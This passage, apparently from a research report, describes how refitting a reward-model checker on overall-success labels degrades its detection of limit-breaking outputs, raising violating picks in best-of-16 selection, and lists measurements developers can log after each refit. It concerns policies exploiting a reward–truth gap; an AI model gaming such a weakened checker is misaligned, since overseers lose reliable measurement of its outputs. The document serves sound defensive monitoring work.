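| New outputs and old ones, labelled for the limits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

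Labels for overall success did the most harm because they taught the checker to detect other faults too. Correct labels for whether an output broke the limits prevented most of the damage, but one checker still got much worse until Cieślak and Łubiński put old outputs back into its training data. When developers use the checker to help pick the best of 16 designs, the share of picks that break the limits rises by 1 to 6 percentage points if the checker has been refitted on labels for overall success.

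Cieślak and Łubiński refitted only small checkers, none the size of a language model. However, the arithmetic behind the falling score and its effect on labelling costs apply at any size. With q at 96%, a random sample of 100 failures would contain only about four formatting errors, so developers who want to keep testing for these errors need to save old examples.

### Measurements to log

Developers who refit a reward model during training could record the following after every round:

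- the true reward of a random sample of new outputs
- the reward–truth gap and calibration error on that sample, and the gap on some of the highest-scoring outputs
- how often the reward model puts the better of two outputs for the same input first
- the frequency and average proxy reward of each known type of failure, next to the average for all outputs
- accuracy on a fixed set of old successes and failures, before and after each refit, with separate labels for each part of the reward
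- how often a more careful labeller, such as an expert with more time, disagrees with the usual labels on outputs that are becoming more common.
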